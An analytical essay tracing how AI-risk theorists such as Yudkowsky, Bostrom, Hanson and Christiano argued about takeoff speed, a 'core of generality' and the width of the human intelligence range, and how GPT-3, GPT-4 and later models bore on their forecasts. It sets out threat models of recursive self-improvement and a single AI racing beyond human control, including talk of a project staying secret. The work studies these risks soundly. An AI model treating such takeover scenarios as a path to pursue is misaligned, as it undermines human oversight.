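# How AI-risk thinkers revised their views on generality and the human range after GPT-3 and GPT-4

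## What risk theorists expected before GPT-3

AI-risk theory is a body of writing, most of it from after 2000, about what would happen if people built machines more capable than themselves. A few authors shaped the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the subject to a wide audience with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky in blog posts over several weeks in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints those posts along with a live debate between them from 2011. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, reopened the debate in 2018.

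Their dispute was about takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Two other disagreements lay behind this dispute, over what general ability consists of and how much separates a dull person from a brilliant one. They had no test case, because the programs that beat people at the time, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, could each do only one thing.

Language models were the test case. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, numbers that an algorithm sets during training. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and the algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct token more likely.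 Nobody chooses which skills the model learns at this stage. It learns some arithmetic or French because both help it predict text. Scaling means giving a model more parameters, more data and more computation.

In 2020, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a scaled-up model of this kind with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Users could get it to attempt a new task by including a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size. GPT-4 accepted images as well as text, wrote working programs and passed professional examinations, but it still failed at some things that most people find easy.

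### Five claims

Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's expectations can be separated into five claims, and evidence against one need not count against the others.

| Claim | Content | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Possible minds extend far above the ablest human. | Possibility |
| B | On that long scale, the stretch from the least to the most able human is small. | Possibility |
| C | AI will therefore cross this stretch in little calendar time. | Speed |
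| D | General competence comes from a distinct core ability, which a system may lack even if it performs many tasks. | Possibility: how a competent mind must be built |
| E | Takeoff is fast, and it happens locally, inside one AI project. | Speed, and who gets ahead |

Yudkowsky argued for claim A from the brain's hardware and from human blunders. In December 2008 he wrote that neurons run at less than a millionth the speed of transistors and transmit signals at less than a millionth the speed of light, so physics should allow a brain that runs a million times faster. He also thought poorly of the brain's software. In *My Childhood Role Model* (23 May 2008), he pointed out that people need their full concentration, with trillions of synapses firing, to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. He also calculated that if an important insight takes five minutes, a mind that spent all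 sixteen waking hours a day having them would have 5,760 a month.

Hanson mostly accepted this. He granted that evolution is a crude designer and had probably left large improvements to find, but he objected to the conclusions Yudkowsky drew. When Yudkowsky said that merely correcting the flaws in how scientists think would speed up their thinking at least a thousandfold, Hanson answered that he could see a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. They nearly agreed on Claim A, but Hanson disputed how soon anyone would make those improvements.

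Claim B became famous through a drawing in the same essay. Yudkowsky wrote that people ordinarily picture intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at the bottom and Einstein at the top. He drew a second line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, and things like the "Jupiter Brain", a hypothetical computer the size of a planet, far to the right. He put the two humans side by side on the grounds that both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that any genetic differences between them are minor compared with those between either of them and a chimpanzee. In a companion essay, *Einstein's Superpowers*, he criticized the habit of treating Einstein as a man with something magical about him, which he had given up after reading a history of the physics that Einstein had to build on.

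Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist, saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky attributed this to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction about planet-sized minds, but that doesn't do much to answer the objection. The drawing doesn't specify what its line measures. The village idiot and Einstein are close together if it measures differences in brain design, but Hofstadter has a case if it measures what a mind can accomplish, since Einstein produced general relativity and the village idiot could not have followed it. Hanson raised a related doubt in 2008, when he asked whether a single "smarts" parameter could summarize what diverse AIs are able to do.

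### Why a narrow range can still take years to cross

Yudkowsky does not mention calendar time in the essay, which is one reason readers could still disagree in 2025 about what the scale had meant. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom presented a similar scale and added that building a machine about as smart as a village idiot would almost certainly take longer than improving that machine until it was much smarter than any human. This is a relative form of claim C, and it does not follow from the scale itself.

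The time AI needs to cross the human range is the width of the range divided by the rate of progress:

T = W / r

Claim B is about W, and claim A is about the range of intelligence above Einstein's. Neither determines r, the speed of progress through the range below his.

Suppose a chimpanzee is at 0, the village idiot at 100 and Einstein at 105 on a scale that runs to 10,000. Claims A and B are then true by a wide margin, and W is 5. These positions don't determine how long an AI takes to cross the human range. An AI that gains 260 points a year crosses it in a week, one that gains 1 point a year takes five years, and one that gains a quarter of a point a year takes twenty.

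If progress is steady, Claim B implies that AI will cross the 5 points between the two humans in a twentieth of the time it took to cover the 100 points below them. Bostrom's comparison rests on this ratio and needs two further premises. The rate must not fall as AI enters the human range, and the points must track how hard the work is for engineers. Yudkowsky measured distance in brain design, which roughly reflects how much evolution changed. Someone building a mind by other means could find the last 5 points harder than the first 100. Even if both premises hold and the first 100 points took a century, the last 5 would take five years, long enough for companies to sell the intermediate systems and for governments to notice them.

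So anyone who held claim C needed a separate reason to expect a high rate. Yudkowsky had two, one based on human evolution and the other on self-improvement.

### The core of generality

Generality is the ability of one system to do well across many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Claim D, the hypothesis of a core of generality, is that this comes from a distinct ability that a system either has or lacks. Yudkowsky's main evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. In *Hard Takeoff*, from December 2008, he noted that chimpanzees share 95% of human DNA and have broadly similar brain anatomy, and that the human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of human size. Yet only humans have a technological civilization. This suggested to him that general intelligence has a threshold, like "a machine that becomes far more powerful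 once the last gear is added".

He hedged this heavily, calling it a light suggestion. The two lineages separated long enough ago for a good deal of complex adaptation, so the leap could be the sum of many small changes. A gear could not literally have been missing, because evolution has to pass through working animals at every step. Perhaps the final change was in motivation, and our ancestors became more curious. In that case, he wrote, we should not expect the same jump in an AI.

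Yudkowsky was much less cautious about what the core of intelligence was not. Cyc is a project, begun by Douglas Lenat in the 1980s, to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, one statement at a time. Yudkowsky proposed testing it by replacing every English name in the program with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before. Cyc, he thought, would retain a few simple mathematical objects and nothing about the real world, because its entries were "fake knowledge", a recording of human sentences. A few days later he said that intelligence lies in being able to learn lots of things, not in knowing lots of things. Hanson answered that a person would fail the test too, since nobody could hold a conversation if each word they spoke or heard were replaced with a fresh random symbol.

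Hanson's answer exposes a difficulty in claim D. On Yudkowsky's view, a program may give right answers on a hundred subjects and still have no core, so a wide range of correct answers does not refute him. To be testable, the claim must specify what a system without the core will be unable to do. In 2008 Yudkowsky predicted that a machine still would not do anything, however much fake knowledge people programmed into it and at whatever expense. But he was talking about knowledge that people type in, whereas pretrained models learn from data.

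### FOOM

Yudkowsky's second reason for expecting rapid progress was recursive self-improvement. On 1 December 2008 he defined the event he expected, which he called FOOM, as a fast, local increase in one AI's capability, taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology.

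While humans design an AI, their brains stay the same as the AI gets better, so the quality of the design work is fixed. Once the AI can redesign its own algorithms, each improvement also improves the designer. Yudkowsky compared this to a bond. If the holder spends the interest, wealth grows linearly, y = m × t. If the holder uses it to buy more bonds, wealth grows exponentially, dy/dt = m × y. He expected real self-improvement to be more extreme than compound interest because it would combine several such loops, each feeding into the others. The process would either die out, because each improvement yielded too little to produce the next, or explode. He thought a gradual rise was unlikely because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a condition he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

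A reader commented under the essay that m can take any value, that no line separates fast from slow, and that one might try estimating m. The example supports this. With dy/dt = m × y, going from 100 to 105 takes about 0.049/m years, which is a week at m = 2.5 per year but nearly five years at m = 0.01, even though the AI is improving itself throughout. Yudkowsky had said in the essay that he did not believe any mathematics could predict the trajectory quantitatively. Another commenter, Phil, asked how he could then rule out a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky replied that human timescales cover a narrow range on a logarithmic scale. A week is about 10^15 sequential operations for a two-gigahertz processor and a century about 10^19, so he thought an AI would probably take less than a week or more than a century. He called this "a pretty naive version" of the story. Phil then pointed out that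 people do the early work on an AI, perhaps for many years, and people work at human speed. This seems to me the stronger point, and I see no good answer to it in Yudkowsky's argument.

Whether claim E implies claim C depends on where self-improvement starts. Yudkowsky expected FOOM once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do it, an ability he thought would arrive as its architecture approached human level. In a comment to Hanson, he allowed "some number of years" for pushing an AI up to the critical point. If that point lies below the village idiot, the AI crosses the whole human range by improving itself, and claim C follows from claim E. If it lies near the level of a good AI researcher, humans have to bring the AI through most of the range themselves. Claim C can then be false even if claim E is true, with several years of middling AI before a sudden takeoff.

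The expected timescale was also looser than the slogan suggested. Ten days after giving his definition, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if a FOOM took two years. Hanson remarked that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping such a project secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander later summarized the expected duration as anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

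Yudkowsky and Bostrom later tried to make the argument more rigorous. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky's central question was the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking ability an AI gains by using what it has to improve itself. Bostrom defined the rate of improvement as the effort applied to the system divided by the system's resistance to improvement, which he called recalcitrance. This is a theory of r, which the drawing leaves out, but neither author had a measurement of it.

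### Hanson and Christiano

Hanson doubted that any single project could get so far ahead. He distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, meaning its many small, modular features. He thought minds improve mostly by accumulating content. He took this idea partly from Lenat, who had concluded from his earlier self-improving program, Eurisko, that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. Because content is easy to share and sell, Hanson expected a large community of developers to advance more or less together. He thought that even twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's power, would multiply it about a million times, which was nowhere near enough to take over the world. In his view, AI researchers kept recombining a few architectural ideas in systems that had too little content. Cyc held such a small fraction of common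 sense that he had little optimism about human-level AI anytime soon.

"Slow" describes only part of Hanson's view. He also read the historical record as suggesting that sometime in the next century, over several years, economic growth would become 100 to 1,000 times faster. If the world economy now doubles about every sixteen years, it would then double every six days to two months. He disagreed that this growth would be local, arguing that the whole AI sector might race ahead but no single machine in a basement would. In 2022 and 2023, other writers judged the two men's views against the evidence from language models.

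Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, of 24 February 2018, defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times anything the world economy has sustained, so "slow" is misleading. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* better describes such trends as "continuous, but fast". Bostrom used the terms differently. He called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries and moderate if it lasted months or years, so a five-year takeoff could be moderate for him and slow for Christiano.

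Christiano argued that somebody would build a somewhat worse general AI before a good one, because worse versions are easier to build, and that the worse one would have almost as large an effect on the world. He therefore expected AI that could grow the economy by perhaps 50% in a year to come before AI that could double it, and guessed that years would separate the two. He conceded that nuclear weapons were a large exception to this pattern. He considered the chimpanzee comparison the best argument for the other side, but replied that evolution had never selected for the ability to do science or build a civilization. These abilities arose as side effects, so they appeared abruptly. Engineers aim at usefulness from the start, so their equivalent of a chimpanzee would already be useful.

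If he is right, a core of generality might exist and still produce no sudden change in the world, because people would already have extracted most of the value from weaker versions. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, reaches a compatible conclusion. The group measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, a single advance equals. It found no convincing argument that AI was more likely than other technologies to produce a large discontinuity, though it left the question open.

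World output is still an awkward measure. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to this use of it, and output can lag behind a technology's capabilities. Christiano's criterion also cannot be applied until growth has risen to several times its present rate, so both camps had to argue from what the machines of the day could and could not do.

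## GPT-3 and the argument over whether it was general, 2020–2021

OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, and most of the researchers who commented on it were unimpressed. Training had cost an estimated $5 million, yet the model did worse than the best specialized systems on many standard tests. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who had followed neural networks from outside the field for years, recalled the consensus two years later in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* as "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". Branwen thought the commenters were focusing on the wrong result.

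The result he cared about was few-shot learning. Suppose a user types four English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fifth English word alone. GPT-3 only continues text, and the likeliest continuation is the French for the fifth word. The model identifies the task from the prompt alone and keeps nothing from it for the next prompt. GPT-3 could do this, with varying success, for translation, arithmetic, anagrams and SAT analogy questions, without being trained specifically for any of them. A chart near the front of the paper showed that larger models gained more than small ones from the same examples.

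In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), Branwen called GPT-3 the "crucial test" of scaling. He reasoned that if scaling didn't work, such a large jump in size should have produced an unimpressive paper, and he concluded from the chart that it did work. He then found people on Twitter arguing that GPT-3 proved the opposite because it wasn't even state of the art, which made him angry enough to write a reply. Both sides had read the same paper, so "unimpressive" was evidently not a sharp criterion. The critics were judging GPT-3 by its benchmark scores, while he was looking at how the model's ability to learn grew with size.

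### Branwen's case for scaling

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Branwen set out the claim that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they only need to train larger networks on more varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data at once. He gave arithmetic as an example. A network can predict a few sums by memorizing them, which is simpler than learning to add, but if the training text contains more sums than the network could store, learning to add becomes simpler. He thought few-shot learning arose in the same way, because web text sets up and continues so many slightly different patterns that a network does better by learning how to pick up a pattern than by learning each one separately.

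OpenAI's researchers had also found that prediction error falls smoothly as computation grows:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here L is the average error in predicting the next token, and C is the computation used in training, in petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a whole day). GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives an error of 1.73. Branwen calculated that a successor with a thousand times the computation would reach 1.24, a fall of 28%. But the formula doesn't predict what a model could do with a 28% lower error. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted, with numbers, that GPT-3's abilities would appear at its size. He expected further drops in error to bring more abilities, and could roughly estimate the computation needed, but he didn't know what those abilities would be.

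Branwen had come to this view slowly. When he first took an interest in AI, in 2004, he regarded people like Hans Moravec, a roboticist who expected intelligence to follow from cheap enough hardware, as numerologists. Even in 2020, Branwen had expected returns to scale to flatten by about 100 billion parameters. "I have to admit, I was wrong and they were right", he wrote. This is one of the clearest reversals published that year, because he stated his old view, the evidence against it and his new view.

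Branwen complained that few others had done the same. Experts had spent 2014 to 2016 explaining why deep learning was overhyped and why brute force could not work, and he knew of few who had since admitted a mistake. He asked anyone still certain that general AI was decades off whether they had predicted GPT-3 in writing, and which task or number would change their minds. These are good questions, and Yudkowsky also found them hard to answer in the conversations of the following year. The rest of the complaint is weaker, because much of it describes the tone in which unnamed authorities reassure the public, and a tone cannot be checked as a forecast can. Branwen also wrongly forecast that few organizations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3 and that an arms race was unlikely. Elsewhere in the same essay he asked whether GPT-3 would start such a race, and in October 2025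 he added a note answering "Roughly, yes."

He listed Moravec, the AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ilya Sutskever and Shane Legg, and Dario Amodei among the few who had seen it coming. Amodei directed research at OpenAI before leaving to co-found the AI company Anthropic, and Yudkowsky later singled him out as well.

### What few-shot learning did to claim D

In 2008 Yudkowsky denied that Cyc had the core of claim D, because people had typed in everything it "knew", and he held that intelligence lay in the ability to learn. This criticism did not apply to GPT-3, which had acquired its knowledge from raw text. It could then pick up a task from a few examples, which looks at least a little like learning.

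There were two ways to interpret this. The ability to learn may come in degrees, and GPT-3 may have had a small amount of it, in which case there is no separate core for it to lack. Or GPT-3 may have used the examples only to select among patterns from its training data, and still lacked the core. Tasks unlike anything in the training data would distinguish these interpretations, but such tasks are hard to find when that data is a large part of the web.

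Branwen denied that intelligence has a core, saying in the 2024 interview that there is no master algorithm and no "special intelligence fluid". He described learning as a search through small programs, each suited to a specific problem, and said that a cleverer person has more computation to search with. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that his smart friends seem to have more general horsepower, not a longer list of tricks. Branwen replied that the horsepower is the computation. When he edited the transcript, he added that newer graphics chips train far smarter networks than old ones, even though they contain no secret that the old ones lack. If this is correct, humans differ from chimpanzees in degree rather than in kind, as GPT-3's successors do from GPT-3.

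Others looked for what GPT-3 could not do. In August 2020 the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an article whose title called the model a "bloviator". *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus 2022) later reported the results of their 157 tests, built from about 80 distinct examples: 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed responses. This is a poor result for a system that is supposed to understand the world, but a system with no common sense at all should not be right nearly half the time unless the examples are easy or the answers are already in its training data.

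GPT-3's failures are hard to interpret because it was trained to predict text, not to give correct answers. Yudkowsky made this point on Twitter in 2020 about a session of *AI Dungeon*, a text game that ran on GPT-3. The player had tried to teach a character called John to recognize balanced parentheses, and John kept getting it wrong. Yudkowsky pointed out that a reader would expect John to keep failing, so a good predictor might write wrong answers even if it could solve the problem. He offered OpenAI $1,000 for a definite answer about what had happened inside the model, but expected nobody to claim it.

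A commenter then gave the same problem to GPT-3 while it simulated a mathematician, a calculator and a Python interpreter. None of these has a reason to act stupid, but GPT-3 still produced nonsense. Another suggested measuring the probability that GPT-3 gives to the correct answer after a description of a clever speaker and after a description of a dim one, on increasingly hard problems. A large gap would show that the model had ability it wasn't displaying. This proposal is better than the original question because it would yield a number. The commenters' experiments favour the simple explanation that GPT-3 could not balance parentheses, but they also show how little a single conversation reveals about a model's limits.

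### Yudkowsky's account of the core

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of long, deliberately almost unedited chat logs in which its researchers argued with people from other groups. Most of the conversations took place between September and November. In mid-September Yudkowsky wrote a line-by-line reply to Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds*, in which he described the core more fully than he had in 2008.

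Yudkowsky wrote that evolution had trained human ancestors to chip handaxes and outwit other monkeys, and that this had produced a "core of overlapping somethingness" that could also build spaceships. He thought that gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters, instead memorized many overlapping shallow patterns, which combined into "a weird pseudo-intelligence" where data was plentiful but did not generalize far beyond that. He conceded that many abilities seemed to appear together between GPT-2 and GPT-3. He also allowed that people might first build something other than a human-like mind, and that it might last for a few years. If GPT-3 counted as such a thing, he added, that period had already begun.

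In Yudkowsky's most concrete suggestion, a hypothetical, chimpanzees already have perceptual systems with some imaginative control, a library of concepts, and memory for episodes and skills, and adding reflection produces a human. He wasn't committed to this particular list, but it illustrates his theory that most of the parts come first and do little until one more makes the whole system general.

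### Ngo's argument from the narrow gap

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, pressed Yudkowsky on this theory that autumn in a conversation that Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. Ngo began by asking how strongly GPT-3's "shallow pattern-memorisation" counted in favour of Christiano's view of AI. Yudkowsky answered that it was some evidence for Amodei's view, which seemed close to Christiano's, because Amodei seemed to have made "something like an advance prediction". But GPT-3 did not persuade him that the same architecture could reach human-equivalent performance if it were extended to 3 × 10^14 parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had, and trained on 10^13 samples.

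Ngo recalled that Christiano had also been optimistic about language models in the summer of 2018, though he didn't know how far OpenAI's work on GPT-2 had got by then. So Yudkowsky credited Amodei with predicting the direction of progress. Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky cited a number or date that Amodei had committed to.

Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made advance predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would do before it became general. Yudkowsky answered "not especially", because he thought his model of the future rarely entitled him to such predictions. But he came close to making one in a Facebook post of 27 January 2016. He called AlphaGo, DeepMind's newly announced Go program, a warning sign, and suggested that the next might be a "similar discontinuous jump in machine programming ability", to things people had thought impossibly hard for AI. By 2021 Codex, OpenAI's code-writing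 descendant of GPT-3, was producing working programs, which fits his suggestion fairly well, though the jump may not have been discontinuous.

Yudkowsky had another reason for not deferring to GPT-3. He had specific ideas about how to build general AI by means other than what he called Stack More Layers, but he would not say what they were. He described the dilemma that publishing a theory of how to build general AI is dangerous if the theory is true, while nothing sound follows from it if it is false. Withholding the theory may well be responsible, but it means that nobody else can check it, and his confidence in a missing core partly rests on it.

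Yudkowsky claimed that learning any specifics would move a person toward his view, and Ngo replied that specifics had moved him away from it. Ngo had once found the comparison with chimpanzees compelling. After looking into the details, he concluded that humans took off partly because of a sharp shift to cultural learning, and that AIs, which learn from human culture from the start, would not repeat that shift. Yudkowsky answered that AIs have their own advantages, since one can run more and more of an AI. Ngo pointed out that, at the time, it was quite hard to get better answers from a trained network by giving it more computation. Yudkowsky said that architectures with that weakness were likely to be replaced by better ones for that reason.

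Ngo then put forward an argument in three claims:

- Before anyone builds a general AI, AIs will be better at scientific research than village idiots.
- Village idiots have the core of general intelligence that, according to Yudkowsky, chimpanzees lack.
- Village idiots and Einsteins have very similar brains, so it would be surprising if the research ability of narrow AI stopped in the small gap between them.

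Yudkowsky had also said that narrow AIs would not surpass humans at science. Together, these claims imply that an AI without the core would get past the village idiot but stop before it reached the good scientist. On the illustrative scale from the previous section, that ceiling has to fall within the 5 points between the idiot and Einstein. Ngo called this a "weirdly narrow range", using Yudkowsky's own picture of that interval to argue against his idea of a core.

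There are three ways to resolve this. One can deny that an AI without the core would ever beat the village idiot at science, accept that it might also beat the scientists, or accept that the gap between idiot and scientist is not so narrow. Yudkowsky mainly took the first. He said that on his present model, the limits of gradient descent without much general intelligence would "fall underneath the village idiot side". Ngo said this sounded like a strong prediction. Yudkowsky hedged his answer, saying he had not thought much about the question before.

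Yudkowsky also now credited the interval "with being a little broader as a target than I used to think", because DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional to world-beating level even though they already had an algorithm that scaled. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and the world's top-ranked player in May 2017. Yudkowsky added that the time needed to cross the interval still seemed to be shrinking, since Go had taken less time than chess.

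This is a real but small revision, and its logic is loose. The time needed to cross the human range is its width divided by the rate of progress (T = W / r), so two years in Go could mean a wider range or slower progress. Yudkowsky attributed the two years entirely to a wider range. The players he had in mind ran from professionals to the best in the world, which is only the top slice of human ability at Go. If that slice took a couple of years, the full range should have taken longer, and he should have widened the interval by more than "a little". GPT-3 played no part in the reason he gave.

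### The tenth percentile, the textbook and the handaxe

The lower end of the interval was also unclear. Yudkowsky said that "village idiot" was probably a poor choice of words, because the stereotype suggests a damaged general intelligence with particular parts missing. Ngo seemed to want something more like *Homo erectus* with language. Ngo said he would be happy with a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Yudkowsky thought that was "super high", and that GPT-3 was nowhere near such a person's level.

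Ngo agreed about common sense but was less sure about abstract science. He said that with the right prompt, GPT-3 would produce something interesting and not totally nonsensical about an advanced topic, and that it would be very hard to get a village idiot to do the same. Yudkowsky doubted this would hold if the village idiot got some training. Ngo was not sure either, but found it plausible for GPT-3 and more plausible for GPT-4, which did not yet exist.

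So Ngo asked for something clear-cut that a 10th-percentile human could do and GPT-3 could not. Yudkowsky suggested making sense at all, or inventing a handaxe when nobody had ever seen one. "You're claiming that 10th percentile humans invent handaxes?" Ngo asked. Yudkowsky fell back on saying that if they don't, GPT-3 certainly doesn't. He added that if only the least able tenth of people had existed, humanity might have taken a very long time to invent science, or never invented it, since science appeared when a few unusually clever people could barely manage it.

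Inventing a handaxe therefore fails as a test for the core. If the 10th-percentile human has the core but can't invent a handaxe, then failing to invent one isn't evidence of lacking the core.

Ngo next proposed giving people an introductory economics textbook for a month, then asking them and GPT-3 what inflation is, whether it rises when the government prints more money, and what happens to a price when supply increases. He asked what share of people would beat GPT-3. Yudkowsky typed a shrug, and gave no figure when Ngo asked whether it was more like 0.5, 5 or 50 percent. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned its answers from textbooks. In a fair comparison, he said, a person would read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation, write new ones and get feedback on whether they sounded real. He thought people at the 10th percentile could learn to write better nonsense than GPT-3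 about a narrow area, though it might take a year of paid work with an editor. He thought they could also learn, if paid well enough, to multiply six-digit numbers on paper, which GPT-3 could not do.

He has a reasonable point about how to compare learners. Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3 had more breadth and less depth than such a person, and that it needed far more training to make progress. If the core is an ability to learn efficiently, researchers could measure it by giving GPT-3 and the person the same small amount of material on an unfamiliar subject. Ngo's textbook is a crude version of that test. But Yudkowsky rejected the textbook because it was unlike GPT-3's training, which makes it harder to think of a test he would have accepted.

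Ngo proposed a longer-term test: whether a later GPT could hold a reasonable position in a debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky asked whether its points would have to be new or could come from the Internet. Ngo doubted that most professors of economics had ever made an argument that no other professor had made, so he chose the easier version, which didn't require new points. Yudkowsky replied that a machine could pass that test without being able to do science. In his view, publication factories of credentialed people rearrange scientific-sounding sentences without producing real progress, and a program might do the same. He recalled that journals had already accepted computer-generated nonsense. Ngo said this position was not unreasonable, but that it made it harder to find tests on which their predictions would differ.

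By this stage Yudkowsky associated the core with discovering new things, which most people who have the core never do. Almost nothing a language model wrote could therefore count against claim D until models started making discoveries. Soares thought the disagreement depended on how useful the "shallow" abilities would become before something dangerous happened.

### Christiano's denial that anything was missing

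Ngo's argument wasn't a problem for Christiano, because he didn't believe in the core. In its index of the conversations, MIRI describes him as arguing that people essentially already have the technology for general AI, with GPT-3 as the example, and only need to scale it up over the coming decades. It describes Yudkowsky as believing that nobody yet knows how to build general AI, and that its arrival will probably be a surprise.

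The difference shows in how Yudkowsky and Christiano explained why GPT-3 earned so little money. In a September conversation with Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky said GPT-3 had few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete". He compared it to a self-driving car that is almost worthless because it handles only 99% of road situations. Christiano said GPT-3 was also "still really dumb", and that this mattered far more than the gaps. In Christiano's picture, the pieces are all there at low quality, and people will raise the quality.

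Christiano said this most plainly in a chat with Yudkowsky. He did not feel that GPT-3 was missing a "core of generality", and he expected it "to gracefully glide up to a human-level foom-ing intelligence". He still expected AI to improve itself eventually, and he and Yudkowsky argued separately about whether the approach to that point would be gradual.

### The five-year forecasts

In the comments under the published transcript, Yudkowsky quoted Christiano's denial and asked him what abilities he expected from Stack More Layers in the next five years, a period that is almost over.

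Christiano answered that larger models, known training methods and simple ways of using more computation at run time would bring continuous improvement in basically everything. He named reasoning, such as proving theorems; learning to learn, such as picking up new motor skills; and automating AI research, including running and proposing experiments. He did not expect any of these to reach human level within five years, and predicted "crappy versions of all of them". He also described a system that would visibly be on track to improve itself, though very slowly and with a dumb kid's judgement. He gave this perhaps a 10% chance, and much more if somebody made a serious effort.

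He was too cautious about theorems. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. The problems require full written proofs, so the models were doing more than a crappy version of theorem-proving.

His forecasts about AI research are harder to score because there is no graded contest for it. His test for the self-improving system was whether he and Yudkowsky both judged it to be clearly on track, so the forecast can't be settled unless they agree.

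Yudkowsky's most definite forecast was about translation. He guessed that the understanding already in a model of GPT-3's size would suffice to translate fluently and faithfully between Chinese and English, given the right training, and that about 170 billion parameters would probably be enough. He declined to say when this would happen. The forecast has held up well, since models with fewer parameters than GPT-3 now translate fluently, if not flawlessly. He said only that he would not be surprised if AI began its final descent in 2022 and finished by 2024, so the world's survival past 2024 counts little against him. He was also right that developers would find ways to turn extra computation into better answers. Since 2024 the leading models have reasoned at length before replying, and they do better when they reason for longer.

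Ngo's guess about GPT-4 came true in 2023, when the model could answer the textbook questions on inflation and discuss most sciences more coherently than a 10th-percentile adult. The sceptical *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that their abstract reasoning would amount to little. The Olympiad results alone refute this, unless one attributes the forecast's failure to later training methods.

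The dispute over the core also depends on whether those methods matter. Developers trained the models of 2026 with both pretraining and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Yudkowsky can argue that reinforcement learning supplied something that stacking layers did not. Christiano can reply that he had allowed for known training methods and simple uses of extra computation. Neither had said in advance which changes would count as more layers and which as a new idea.

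Yudkowsky's guess about the ceiling has held up less well. If today's models still lack the core, then systems without it have gone far past the village idiot, and past nearly everyone in competition mathematics. If they have the core, they acquired it by gradient descent on large networks descended from the architecture he doubted would produce it. He can keep claim D in either case, but he can't keep both the ceiling he gave Ngo in 2021 and his doubts about that route.

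## Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual or sudden progress, 2021–2022

Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 lacked something essential, and Christiano disagreed. Settling that question would not tell them what the last years before very powerful AI would look like, which they debated in the autumn of 2021. On 22 November MIRI (2021) published Yudkowsky's reply to *Takeoff Speeds* and the conversation that followed it. Three days later MIRI (2021) published a longer conversation that included Cotra, who spent much of it trying to work out where the other two differed.

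The dispute matters mainly because it affects how people should prepare, as Alexander explained in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. If AI improves gradually, people can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, and governments have time to react. If it improves suddenly, researchers have to get the safety work right beforehand, without trial and error. Christiano, the more gradualist of the two, told Alexander that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

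### Why Christiano expected smooth progress

Christiano's case for gradual progress rested on two generalizations. If many people work on a problem and make steady progress, a giant jump is surprising. And if a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will work on it. A crowded field has already used up its easy improvements, so a new idea adds little, while a newcomer to a neglected field can leap ahead. He thought AI close to transforming the world would be extremely valuable, and that its developers would be competing with an industry that had invested trillions of dollars. In 2021 he estimated spending on AI research at closer to $10 billion a year.

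He offered these as claims about what usually happens. They also depend on a separate forecast that the money will arrive before the dangerous systems do. Christiano said that if AI caused a takeoff as early as 2025, some of his assumptions would have failed and he wouldn't have much confidence in the rest.

He applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. One commenter suggested a simple model. Let I be the ability of AI systems, H the ability that people add each year, and r the rate at which AI ability adds to itself:

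dI/dt = H + r × I

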